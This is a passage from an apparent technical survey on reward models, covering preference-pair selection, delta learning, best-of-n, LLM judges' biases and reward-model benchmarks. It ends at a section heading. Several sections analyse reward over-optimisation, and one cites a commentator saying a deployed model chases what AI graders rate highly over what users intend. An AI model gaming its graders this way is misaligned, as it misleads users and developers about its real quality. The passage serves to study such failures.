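The best pairs also depend on the policy being trained. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much training on each pair would reduce a model's loss on held-out preferences. In two small models, training on the third of pairs with the lowest estimated benefit increased the loss on unseen pairs, training on the highest third led to overfitting, and training on the middle third worked best. A pair that helped one model could harm another, so a single quality score from an outside reward model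 can't identify the best data for every model.

Calculating these estimates for 5,000 pairs took ten hours on a model with a billion parameters. The team replaced them with two measures that took five minutes, one of them the policy's implicit reward gap. Training on the 50% to 64% of the data selected by these measures raised the average win rate by 13.58% compared with training on all of it.

### How a scoring error spreads

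The effect of a small reward model error can grow when developers repeat the selection, even if the error itself stays the same. Suppose half of a policy's answers end with a pointless summary, and the reward model overrates those answers by half a standard deviation. Quality otherwise follows the same bell curve in both groups. If developers sample 16 answers per prompt and keep the highest scorer, about 71% of the kept answers will have a summary. If the policy learns to write summaries at that rate and developers repeat the process with the same reward model, the share rises to 86% in the second round and about 94% in the third.

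*BEACON* (2025) describes a DPO loop in which a fixed reward model picks the best and worst of 16 answers from the current policy in every round. The Llama 2 team instead trained new reward models as fresh human labels arrived, which at least gives people a chance to correct the drift.

Training on preference pairs can magnify a difference between answers much more than imitation does. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) started with a model that wrote an average of 5.9 bold headings per answer. After fine-tuning on answers with three headings, it wrote 4.4. They then used DPO to train the same starting model to prefer answers with three headings to answers with two, and it wrote 81.1, turning almost every word into a heading. The model had learned to write more headings, and it went far beyond the number in the examples. A reward model that slightly favors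 headings would introduce the same kind of difference into the pairs it selects, though mixed with many others.

Developers can guard against biases they know about, such as length bias. The LLM-jp-4 team discarded pairs in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. Zhang, Liu and colleagues balanced their reward models' training data by length and added a length penalty, because a length bias in those models would have skewed the selection. Both precautions target length, so they would not catch a bias that nobody had thought to measure.

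### Delta learning: pairs without scores

The headings experiment tested an idea proposed by Geng and colleagues, that a policy can learn from the difference, or delta, between two answers even when it could write a better answer than either. If so, developers can make preference pairs without scoring any answers, by taking the chosen answer from one model and the rejected answer from a weaker one, usually a smaller model of the same family.

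The main test started with Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks. Training it on the original Tülu 3 preference data, for which GPT-4o judged answers from much stronger models at a cost of about $10,000, raised the average to 63.0. Training it instead on pairs that always ranked Qwen 2.5 3B's answer above Qwen 2.5 1.5B's raised the average to 63.4. Geng and colleagues then had GPT-4o relabel the Qwen pairs. It chose the larger model's answer in 80.5% of them, and training on its labels gave an average of 62.9, so judging the answers individually brought no overall benefit for these pairs.

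Gains grew with the delta but levelled off once it averaged about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale. Improving the chosen answers also stopped helping much once they were as good as the policy's own, which seems to contradict Pan, Cai and colleagues. Both teams trained the same starting model, so the disagreement presumably comes from their data and tests. Geng and colleagues averaged results over many skills, whereas Pan, Cai and colleagues found their largest gains in chat.

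*Olmo 3* applied the idea to reasoning. The older judging pipeline needs answers from a variety of models, but few open models published their reasoning at the time, so the team paired answers from Qwen3 32B with answers from Qwen3 0.6B. An early 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 averaged 70.3 on a set of benchmarks. Fine-tuning it on the larger model's answers alone lowered the average to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) reuses this dataset for a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its sub-networks. DPO lowered this model's accuracy at first, and helped only after the team turned off the mechanisms that spread work evenly among the sub-networks.

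It is less clear what the policy learns from such pairs. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on maths pairs with every combination of right and wrong answers. All four combinations raised its score, from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%. Even pairs in which the chosen answer was wrong and the rejected one right helped, so correctness can't explain all of the gain.

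Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argue that the policy may simply learn to recognise which model wrote an answer. Suppose the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%. A classifier that looks only for bullet points then identifies the chosen answer with probability

½ + ½ × |0.8 − 0.3| = 75%

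Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't reduce this figure. In the actual data, Qwen3 4B wrote the longer answer in 82% of its pairs with Qwen3 0.6B, whereas the chosen answer was longer in only 55% of pairs in a judged dataset drawn from many models. On maths answers from one pair of models, a classifier given only formatting features perfectly separated chosen answers from rejected ones.

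Training on the judged dataset raised the average score of OLMo2-1B-SFT by 4.80 points, while training on data from single pairs of models lowered it by 0.14 on average. The policies trained on single-pair data became much better at telling chosen from rejected answers but did not improve on the benchmarks. This is hard to reconcile with Geng and colleagues' results, although selection may explain part of the difference, because their 63.4 came from the best of three small-model pairs. The other two reached 59.3 and 61.1.

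Curci and colleagues then drew answers from nine models ranked by benchmark results, again without a judge. Average gains rose for three of the four policies they trained, in one case from 0.82 to 2.00 points, but stayed well below those from the judged data. Mixing models makes it harder to guess the label from one model's habits, but judging individual answers apparently provides a further benefit. When the Olmo team built the data for its non-reasoning chat model, it also found that pairs labelled by an LLM judge added to the gains from delta learning.

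Preference data can therefore be useful without a reward model, or even a score for each answer, as long as there is some reason to believe that the chosen answers are better on average. In delta learning, that reason is what developers already know about the models' overall quality. This knowledge comes from benchmarks and earlier human comparisons, so it is least reliable where they are weak. Always choosing the larger model's answer also introduces systematic errors, such as favouring whatever formatting that model uses.

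## Judging and selecting answers with reward models

A reward model can also be useful without further training. Developers use its scores to choose which of several answers a user sees and to decide which of two finished models is better. Neither use changes the policy's weights, so the harm from a scoring error is limited to the answer or test result.

### Best-of-n

In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. This is rejection sampling without the fine-tuning. It takes about n times as much compute to answer every prompt, whereas training is done once. Researchers also use best-of-n to test reward models quickly, because it needs no training run.

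How far best-of-n shifts the policy's answers doesn't depend on which reward model does the scoring. Give each possible answer a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the policy's answers that score below it. A sampled answer wins if the other n − 1 samples all score lower, which happens with probability u^(n−1), and there are n chances to draw it. Best-of-n therefore multiplies the answer's probability by n × u^(n−1). The KL divergence from the original policy is the average logarithm of this factor over the winning answers:

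KL = ∫₀¹ n u^(n−1) log(n u^(n−1)) du = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16 this gives 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8 nats, the unit of divergence for natural logarithms. The calculation assumes that no two answers tie, so in general the formula is an upper bound. For example, if a policy gives the same answer every time, the divergence is zero however large n is.

The table shows how the effects grow, assuming that scores follow a bell curve. In the last column, 1% of the policy's answers are assumed to contain a flaw that makes the reward model mistakenly score them above all the others.

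| n | KL bound (nats) | Average score of the winner, in standard deviations above the mean | Winners with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 4% |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 15% |
| 64 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 47% |
| 256 | 4.5 | 2.8 | 92% |

Over-optimisation can happen without any training. Going from 16 samples to 256 takes 16 times as much compute and raises the average score by one standard deviation, but the flaw goes from occasional to nearly universal.

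Since u is never above 1, best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as likely as before, whereas the KL-penalised objective used in training sets no such limit. Best-of-n also uses only the order of the scores, so their scale doesn't affect the choice.

How much users gain depends on whether the reward model can find the good answers in the sample. If a policy solves a maths problem 30% of the time, 16 independent attempts include at least one correct answer with probability 99.7%. A perfect reward model would therefore almost always select a correct answer, while random selection would still do so only 30% of the time.

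When problems have a short final answer, developers can rely less on a single high score by voting. Suppose three solutions end in 12 and score 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, while one ends in 15 and scores 0.9. Best-of-n returns 15. A vote weighted by score returns 12, because its three scores add up to 1.2. Voting fails when the policy makes the same mistake repeatedly, and it doesn't apply to letters or essays, because no two answers match.

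### Scoring steps and partial answers

The reward models described so far score a finished answer. A process reward model instead scores each step of a solution, usually with the probability that the step is correct. If only the last step of a ten-step solution is wrong, the model can give the first nine steps high scores and the last a low one.

To choose between whole solutions, developers have to combine the step scores into one number. Multiplying them gives the probability that every step is right, if errors are independent. Ten steps scored 0.98 each give 0.82, and replacing one of them with a step scored 0.3 lowers the product to 0.25. But thirty steps at 0.98 give only 0.55, so the product penalises a long solution even if nothing in it looks wrong. Taking the lowest step score avoids this but ignores every other step.

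Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) had people label about 800,000 steps in solutions to maths problems, then trained a process reward model, which scores each step, on those labels. When they used it to choose among 1,860 solutions per problem, the chosen solution was correct on 78.2% of problems, against 72.4% for a reward model that scored whole solutions and 69.6% for majority voting. The two reward models were trained on different data, so the gap between them may not come only from scoring steps, but scoring steps also did better in a smaller controlled experiment.

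Labelling steps by hand is expensive, so later teams often estimated the labels by sampling several continuations from each step and counting how many reached the known answer. If six of eight continuations succeed after step 3 and none after step 4, step 4 is probably wrong. The count also depends on the policy that writes the continuations. It can be low after a correct step because the policy can't finish the argument, or high after a wrong step because the policy later corrects the mistake.

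Scores for unfinished answers make it possible to steer the policy while it writes. The simplest form of score-guided decoding samples several next sentences or steps, keeps the most promising, and continues from there. A finer version adjusts the probability of each next token:

p(token) ∝ π_ref(token) × exp(V / β)

Here V is a score for the text so far with that token added. Suppose the reference model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, their scores are 1.0 and 2.0, and β is 1. The weights become 0.6 × 2.72 = 1.63 and 0.3 × 7.39 = 2.22, so the second token is now more likely. If V equals β times the logarithm of the average of exp(r/β) over all the ways the reference model might finish the text, this procedure samples exactly from the optimal policy that reinforcement learning is meant to reach.

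Nobody can compute that average for a real model, so V has to be estimated. An ordinary reward model estimates it poorly because it was trained on complete answers and has little basis for scoring half a sentence. Developers can train a separate scorer for partial texts, but they still have to run it on many candidates at every step, whereas best-of-n needs only one score for each of its n complete answers.

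### Standing in for human raters

Developers also use reward model scores to evaluate models. In the common format, two models answer the same few hundred prompts, an LLM judge picks the better answer to each, and the result is each model's share of wins. A reward model can replace the judge by scoring both answers and picking the one with the higher score. To grade agents, which act over many steps, developers give the judge a record of the run and ask whether the task succeeded. The judge needs evidence such as test logs or the final state of the files, since the agent's own account of its work may be wrong.

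Model judges are cheaper and faster than human raters. A fixed judge with fixed prompts also lets a team compare model versions months apart, which is hard to do with a changing group of contractors. If the team replaces the judge, the new scores can't be compared directly with the old ones.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) provided the evidence that made LLM judges popular. On its 80 multi-turn questions, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of comparisons, while humans agreed with each other on 81%. With ties included, agreement fell to 66% for GPT-4 and 63% for the humans. A judge can agree with humans more often than they agree with each other by predicting the majority view.

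A judge can identify the better of two models even if it misjudges some individual pairs of answers. Suppose people prefer model A's answers 60% of the time, and the judge agrees with them on 80% of pairs, regardless of which model's answer they prefer. A's measured win rate is then 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56%. The lead is smaller, but A is still ahead, and with enough prompts the difference will be detectable.

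A biased judge can reverse the result of a comparison between two models. Suppose the judge picks the longer answer in 10% of pairs, regardless of quality, and judges the rest perfectly. If model A always writes the longer answer and should win 48% of the time, its reported win rate is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.48, or about 53%. Adding more prompts narrows the confidence interval around that wrong figure but does not correct the bias.

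### Order, length and self-preference

Many judges are sensitive to which answer comes first. Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 pairs of similar answers from GPT-3.5 in both orders, and its verdict was consistent for only 65% of the pairs. Newer models still have this problem on difficult material. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked current models to choose between AI safety research proposals, and reversing the order changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points.

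The usual remedy is to ask the judge twice, once in each order, and average the results. If a judge gives a proposal a 60% chance of being better when it comes first and 35% when it comes second, the average is 47.5%. Averaging removes the advantage of position, but it can't make up for a judge's failure to tell which proposal is better. Baig and colleagues averaged over both orders, and the models whose judgements shifted most with order still tended to be the least accurate.

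Length is harder to correct, because longer answers are sometimes better. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked a GPT-4 model for concise or verbose answers and compared these with its standard answers. Its win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, depending only on the requested length. They then fitted a regression that predicted the judge's verdict from the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the question, and used it to calculate what the win rate would be if the answers were equally long. This narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. The correction can also remove credit for useful detail.

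Judges may also favour their own answers. In the 2023 study, GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10 percentage points higher than human raters did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate about 25 points higher, though the data were too limited to establish a bias. A strong model may also rate its own answers highly because they are good. Distinguishing bias from quality requires human ratings of the same answers, or questions with known solutions.

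*TASTE* avoids this problem because Claude Opus 4.6 wrote both proposals in every pair, so a preference for its own style would give neither an obvious advantage.

### When the trainer's scorer also grades the result

A reward model shouldn't evaluate the answers it selected, and best-of-n sampling is the simplest example of why. With 16 samples, the highest-scoring answer averages 1.8 standard deviations above the mean score, even if the scores are pure noise. If scores and true quality follow a joint bell curve with a correlation of 0.5, the selected answer's true quality averages only 0.9 standard deviations above the mean. A developer who reports the reward model's scores for the selected answers will therefore overstate the improvement by a factor of two.

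Training creates the same problem in a less visible form. The policy learns to produce whatever its reward model scores highly, including mistakes, and evaluating it with the same reward model makes both the real improvements and the mistakes look like progress. A different scorer helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes. Suppose training raises true quality by 0.3 points and adds another 0.5 points to the score through errors in the reward model. The measured gain is 0.8 points with the training scorer and 0.7 with a judge that shares four-fifths of those errors. The judge's result could easily be mistaken for independent confirmation.

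Judges from the same model family, or trained on the same preference data, are likely to share errors. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *Preference Leakage* that judges favoured models whose training data was written by a model related to the judge. Two models counted as related if they were the same model, if one had learned from the other, or if both came from the same family. A developer can introduce this bias without reusing a reward model, for example by generating training answers with one company's model and evaluating with its successor.

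A policy that has learned to score well with automated graders may also disappoint its users. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user intended. He also describes most user feedback as negative. These are impressions rather than measurements, but a model that behaved this way would do better in automated evaluations than with its users.

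A small set of human labels can correct an automated evaluation. Suppose a judge gives a model a 62% win rate over 10,000 prompts. People also rated the answers to 300 of those prompts, and on that subset the win rate is 61% by the judge's ratings and 55% by theirs. Subtracting the six-point difference from 62% gives a corrected estimate of 56%.

How much human work this saves depends on how often the judge and the raters agree. If they agree on 90% of pairs, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 1.8 points, compared with 2.9 points from the 300 human labels alone. At 75% agreement, the standard error is about 2.9 points with or without the judge, so this simple correction saves no work. Giving the judge's verdicts less weight restores a modest benefit.

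### TASTE: judging research proposals

Agreement is harder to reach when the work is hard to judge. *TASTE* tests whether models can recognise which AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. This ability matters for plans to automate safety research, because no unit test can show that a proposal is worth months of work.

Baig and colleagues started with 93 human-written proposals from a research fellowship at Anthropic. They had Opus 4.6 infer questions that might have motivated them, added some questions of their own, and kept 45. The model then wrote 135 new proposals, three for each question. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. A score of 5 meant a proposal was comparable to one from a full-time safety researcher. Four researchers independently rated each set of proposals, then discussed their disagreements in pairs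 and revised their scores.

Before discussion, researchers in different pairs agreed on 53% of comparisons, barely better than chance. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others came from misreading the text. Agreement reached 68% for strongly confident judgements made after discussion, but was below 60% for every other combination of confidence and discussion stage.

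The final benchmark keeps only judgements held with strong confidence after discussion, where the proposals' scores differed by at least two points. It also uses each proposal at most ten times, because one would otherwise have appeared in 40 of 166 pairs. This left 92 pairs. The human comparison figure of 77% is an estimate, because often no second researcher had scored both proposals in a pair. Baig and colleagues instead drew a score for each proposal from researchers who hadn't discussed it with the original rater, and checked which was higher. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

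The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' labels on 60% of pairs. All the other models, including some that lead tests of practical work, were within two standard deviations of chance. With so few pairs, each result is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. The gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is clearer than the ranking of the models below it.

Fable 5 improved with more reasoning, from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum effort. It was the only model to improve with extra computation both when comparing proposals and when scoring them one at a time. Giving models examples of researchers' preferences helped some but not others. In their written justifications, models given examples often relied on crude cues, such as which techniques a particular researcher had liked before.

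The models also gave too much weight to whether a proposal answered its motivating question, despite instructions not to focus on this. It appeared to drive 42% of their predictions when both proposals addressed the same question, compared with 5% when the questions differed. Removing the question improved accuracy by 17 percentage points on the 18 same-question pairs. That sample is small, but Fable 5's results point the same way. Its accuracy was 69% on the 74 pairs with different questions. If that figure and the overall accuracy of 60% come from the same setup, it was right on only about 23% of the same-question pairs. The weakness may therefore lie partly in how models apply the criteria, which would be easier to fix than a general inability to judge research.

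A commenter on the version of *TASTE* posted to the LessWrong forum objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time or resources to form a considered opinion. The schedule supports this for the researchers, who had ninety minutes of reading and an hour of discussion for 15 proposals, or ten minutes each. The labels therefore reflect quick expert impressions, and nobody carried out the projects to see which were worth doing. A model could disagree with the researchers and be right, though accuracy near 50% gives no sign that the models hold a consistent alternative view.

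Models do much better at the related skill of directing experiments. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems and had them design experiments, read the results and decide what to try next. Unlike the judges in *TASTE*, these models could find out that an idea was bad by trying it. A fixed coding agent did the programming, so that coding ability wouldn't affect the comparison. Twenty-four human experts also took part, and the best human attempt at each problem served as the baseline. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as this baseline (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost per run.

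## How reward models are tested

The most direct test of a reward model is to train a policy with it and see whether the policy's answers improve. This takes a training run for every reward model, and the result also depends on the policy, the prompts and the training settings. Researchers therefore usually take answers whose relative quality they already know and check whether the reward model scores the better ones higher.

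### Ranking accuracy

A typical test item is a prompt with two answers, one of them labelled as better. The reward model scores each answer separately and passes if the better one gets the higher score. Its ranking accuracy is the share of items it passes, and random scores would give 50%.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example about Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment in physics. A reward model gave 4.48 to a correct one-sentence explanation, 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" wrongly changed to "entanglement", and 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong sentence. The correct answer outscored one wrong answer but not the other, so the accuracy is 50%. The lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of ten points would. This suits best-of-n, which uses only the ranking of answers, but reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between scores.

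Accuracy measures how often a reward model agrees with the labels, so it depends on how the labels were made. If people chose the better answers, even an ideal reward model will score below 100%, because people disagree with each other. If an LLM judge chose them, a reward model trained on that judge's choices will score higher for sharing its biases. Unit tests and known answers give more reliable labels, but only for some tasks. Benchmark builders can also produce a worse answer on purpose, by inserting an error or by using a weaker model, as in delta learning. If they use a weaker model, a reward model may be able to pick the better answer by style alone.

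### The main benchmarks

The Allen Institute for AI released the first benchmark for reward models, *RewardBench*, in March 2024. It covers ordinary chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. The *RewardBench* paper describes pairs of responses that differ in a subtle but checkable way, such as a bug or an incorrect fact. Three of the first five models on the leaderboard were policies trained with DPO, which can serve as reward models through their implicit rewards. Researchers still use the benchmark, and *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, a November 2026 paper on generative reward models, reports results on its nearly 3,000 pairs.

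RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can tell correctness from style. For most of its 1,327 prompts, GPT-4o wrote both the right and the wrong answer, so recognising the stronger model doesn't help. Liu, Yao and colleagues then produced each answer in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold text. This gives nine pairings of a right and a wrong answer per prompt. In "normal" pairings both answers have the same style. In "easy" ones the right answer has the more elaborate style, and in "hard" ones the wrong answer does. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists the results for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, a leading open reward model of 2024: 88.9% on easy pairings, 71.9% on normal ones and 42.1% on hard ones. Although it averaged 67.6%, it did worse than chance on the hard pairings.

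Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE, 2024) measures human preference and correctness separately. The preference part uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two chatbots. The correctness part uses right and wrong answers to questions from five existing benchmarks, including the maths test MATH. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) points out that the correctness part risks contamination. Developers also use those five benchmarks to test finished policies, so a team that tunes its reward model on the same questions cannot treat the policy's results on them as independent evidence.

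RMB (2024) has 25,845 items from 49 practical applications, according to *Reason Only When Needed* (2026). An LLM judge supplied the preferences. Besides pairs, RMB includes a best-of-n part, in which the reward model must rank one answer above several others. This is closer than comparing pairs to how developers use reward models to select answers.

JudgeBench (2024) uses pairs of answers to difficult questions on knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding, with one answer in each pair objectively right. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o picked the right answer in 59.8% of pairs, and in only 50.6% of those about knowledge. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, at its highest effort setting, scored 86.2% overall and got every coding pair right. Judging such pairs seems to take much the same skill as solving the problems. NVIDIA's model card, as reprinted by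 the hosting company FriendliAI, lists a score of 87.4% for the generative reward model used to train Nemotron 3 Nano.

More recent benchmarks cover particular kinds of writing, such as *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) for long texts and *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) for research reports.

### How RewardBench saturated

By early 2025, the best open reward models scored about 95% on RewardBench, which left little room to tell them apart. Liu, Zeng and colleagues compared 31 leading open reward models on RewardBench and on newer benchmarks. Across all 31 models, those that did better on RewardBench also tended to do better on the newer benchmarks. But as RewardBench scores rose from about 80% to above 90%, scores on the other benchmarks variously improved, fell or stayed about the same.

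The table shows some of their results, in per cent. The last column averages the five newer scores.

| Model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | PPE preference | PPE correctness | RMB | JudgeBench | Average of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as judge | 84.2 | 74.5 | 67.3 | 69.2 | 70.6 | 64.8 | 69.3 |
| GPT-4o, as judge | 86.7 | 73.1 | 67.7 | 67.1 | 73.8 | 59.8 | 68.3 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 89.0 | 71.3 | 59.2 | 64.1 | 57.8 | 63.5 | 63.2 |
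| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 93.1 | 64.7 | 62.2 | 62.5 | 66.6 | 62.9 | 63.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 94.3 | 67.6 | 63.6 | 61.9 | 69.4 | 66.5 | 65.8 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1 | 75.4 | 64.2 | 64.4 | 70.5 | 70.2 | 68.9 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the lowest RewardBench score in the table and the highest average on the other five benchmarks. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model scores four points higher than OffsetBias on RewardBench but more than six points lower on RM-Bench.

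Of the top 20 models on RewardBench, 16 used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data. Their high scores are therefore far from independent, and a weakness in the shared data could affect most of them. Liu, Zeng and colleagues had a reason to stress the weaknesses of earlier models, since they were introducing their own, but their scores support this criticism.

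Developers had probably also adapted their models to RewardBench. Malik and colleagues trained reward models without aiming for a high RewardBench score. Across 17 of these, RewardBench scores correlated at 0.97 with scores on the team's new benchmark, RewardBench 2. The two scores agreed less closely among models from other developers, which the team reads as a possible sign of "metric capture". This can happen unintentionally, since a developer who tries several datasets and keeps whichever gives the best RewardBench score will gradually fit the benchmark's quirks. Some models may also have been trained on test items, and the code of Ai2's *reward-bench* leaderboard includes a list of "contaminated models".

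The labels may also have favoured some reward models. According to *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026), RewardBench's design favours those trained on preferences that GPT-4 generated.

### RewardBench 2

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six domains. About 70% are unpublished questions that people asked chatbots, collected with their consent. Malik and colleagues checked the prompts against 20 common benchmarks to rule out overlap. They took the answers from 20 models, partly because they had found reward models slightly favour answers from their own base model.

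In five of the domains, each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones. One maths item asks what kind of triangle has angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. The right answer is an acute scalene triangle, and all three wrong answers are obtuse triangles. Suppose a reward model scores the right answer 1.9 and the wrong ones 2.1, 1.2 and 0.4. It fails the item because one wrong answer scored higher than the right one, even though the other two scored lower. Random scores would pass 25% of items.

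Leading reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench. Much of the drop may come from the format, because RewardBench 2 has models choose among four answers instead of two. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, a model that picks the right answer in 90% of pairs will pick it out of four only about 78% of the time.

The sixth domain, Ties, covers questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow." A reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong should be larger than the spread among the right answers. Suppose it gives red 2.0, green 1.7 and violet 1.4, with the other colours of the rainbow in between, and gives brown 0.9. The model meets the first condition because every right answer beats brown, but it fails the second because violet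 beats brown by only 0.5, while red beats violet by 0.6. Training a policy on these scores would reward a change from violet to red more than a change from brown to violet.

The table gives the results for the top-scoring model in the paper, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, and for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as a prompted judge.

| Domain | Prompts | What the right answer does | How the team set the labels | Skywork (%) | Gemini (%) |
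|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Avoids factual errors | Agreement between two LLM judges | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Obeys an exact constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" | Programmed checks | 66.3 | 61.9 |
| Maths | 183 | Reaches the correct result | Majority vote, then a check by hand | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 450 | Refuses or complies as appropriate | Rubrics, then a check by hand | 96.7 | 88.1 |
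| Focus | 495 | Answers the question asked | Wrong answers respond to an altered question | 98.4 | 80.5 |
| Ties | 102 | Gives any of the valid answers | By hand | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| Overall | 1,865 | | | 84.1 | 79.5 |

Reward models do worst at precise instruction following, where 15 of the 21 top models listed by Malik and colleagues scored 50% or less. This is odd, since a short program can check the constraints perfectly. Scores in this domain are also among the least precise. With 160 prompts, a score of 42% is uncertain by about eight percentage points either way. The overall score weights every domain equally, so each of these prompts counts about three times as much as one from the Focus domain.

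These results date from 2025 and leave out current frontier models, but the Skywork model still ranked second, with the same 84.1%, in a June 2026 comparison in *Skill-RM*. Liu, Zeng and colleagues report 86.5% for an experimental version trained on more data.

A low score doesn't always mean that a model is unable to judge. In *Beyond Rubrics*, Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash as a judge on every domain except Ties, and it averaged 68.3%. They then used 100 examples from each domain to write guides on how to compare answers, and added these guides to the judge's prompt. On the remaining items its average rose to 86.8%, with no change to its weights. Accuracy on Safety rose from 68.0% to 96.4%, presumably because the judge already had the ability but lacked the benchmark's criteria for which requests a model should refuse. Accuracy on precise instruction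 following rose from 45.0% to 76.1%, though that domain had only 60 test items left.

### Does the score predict useful choices?

A benchmark score is most useful if it predicts how well a reward model will work in practice. Malik and colleagues tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict best-of-n performance, using 113 reward models. They had Tülu-3-8B-SFT write 16 answers to each prompt from seven existing tests, which cover maths, coding, reasoning, factual knowledge, instruction following and chat. They then graded the answers each reward model picked. The models' average grades had a correlation of 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores.

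Scores in the Factuality domain best predicted the overall result, and Maths scores predicted results in maths and coding especially well. Focus and Ties scores were less predictive, perhaps because none of the seven tests measures the skills those two domains cover.

The team deliberately chose a fairly weak policy, because stronger ones got so many of their 16 answers right that the reward model's choice among them mattered less. The correlation of 0.87 therefore applies to policies that still fail often.

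The correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and best-of-16 results depends partly on including some very poor reward models. The paper gives individual scores for 17 models, including three that did badly after the team trained them on flipped preference labels. The correlation is about 0.92 for all 17 models but only about 0.66 without those three. For example, a model that scored 60.0 on the benchmark averaged 53.6 in the best-of-16 test, higher than the 50.0 averaged by a model that scored 66.7. So RewardBench 2 is better at identifying bad reward models than at ranking decent ones. It predicted reinforcement learning results less reliably, since the match between reward model and policy also mattered there.

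### Personal preferences and separate qualities

Most of these benchmarks treat one answer as better for everyone. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) instead contains 2,830 pairs of answers built around what a particular user wanted. The questions came from real users and covered the arts, lifestyle and society, and each had a list of points that the user cared about. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer to cover those points and another to avoid them. Human raters scored the first kind above 4.8 out of 5 for meeting the user's criteria, and the second kind below 1.5.

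The best accuracy was 75.94%, which Gemini 3 Flash reached on the lifestyle questions. The reward models received no information about the user in the main test, so their accuracy should have been close to 50% if the answers in each pair differed only in personal fit. Ma and colleagues attribute the higher figure to overlap between users' criteria and what people prefer in general. In their own ratings, the chosen answers were also more helpful, averaging between 4.89 and 4.97 depending on the topic, compared with 4.30 to 4.55 for the rejected ones. The benchmark therefore measures a mixture of personal fit and general quality.

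Adding a user's past questions to the prompt made the reward models less accurate. When a separate model first used those questions to predict the user's criteria, accuracy recovered and often rose above its original level.

Ma and colleagues also had six reward models choose among 16 answers from a small policy model, and an LLM judge graded the choices against the user's criteria. The models' ranking by benchmark score had a correlation of only 0.26 with their ranking by the judge's grades. Two earlier personalised test sets each had a correlation of 0.09. With six models, unrelated rankings typically produce correlations of about 0.45 in either direction, so this test is too small to show that the benchmark predicts useful choices.

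An overall accuracy figure also doesn't show which qualities a reward model can detect. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) examine the hidden state from which the model computes its score. They keep the reward model's weights fixed and train a small classifier to predict one quality, such as harmlessness, correctness or verbosity, from the hidden state. If the classifier succeeds, the hidden state contains that information, although the score may not use it. The classifier separated harmful answers from harmless ones with 90.9% accuracy for GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B but only 54.5% for the smaller RM-Gemma-2B. Accuracy was 68.7% for Gemma-2-2B, a general language model similar in size to RM-Gemma-2B but with no reward training.

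## What reward models learn besides human preference

The loss that trains a reward model depends only on how well its scores predict which answers people chose, not on their reasons for choosing them. If labellers choose accurate answers, and accurate answers also tend to be longer, more confident or better formatted, then each of these traits helps predict the choice, and the model can learn to reward it.

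### How a useful cue becomes a wrong rule

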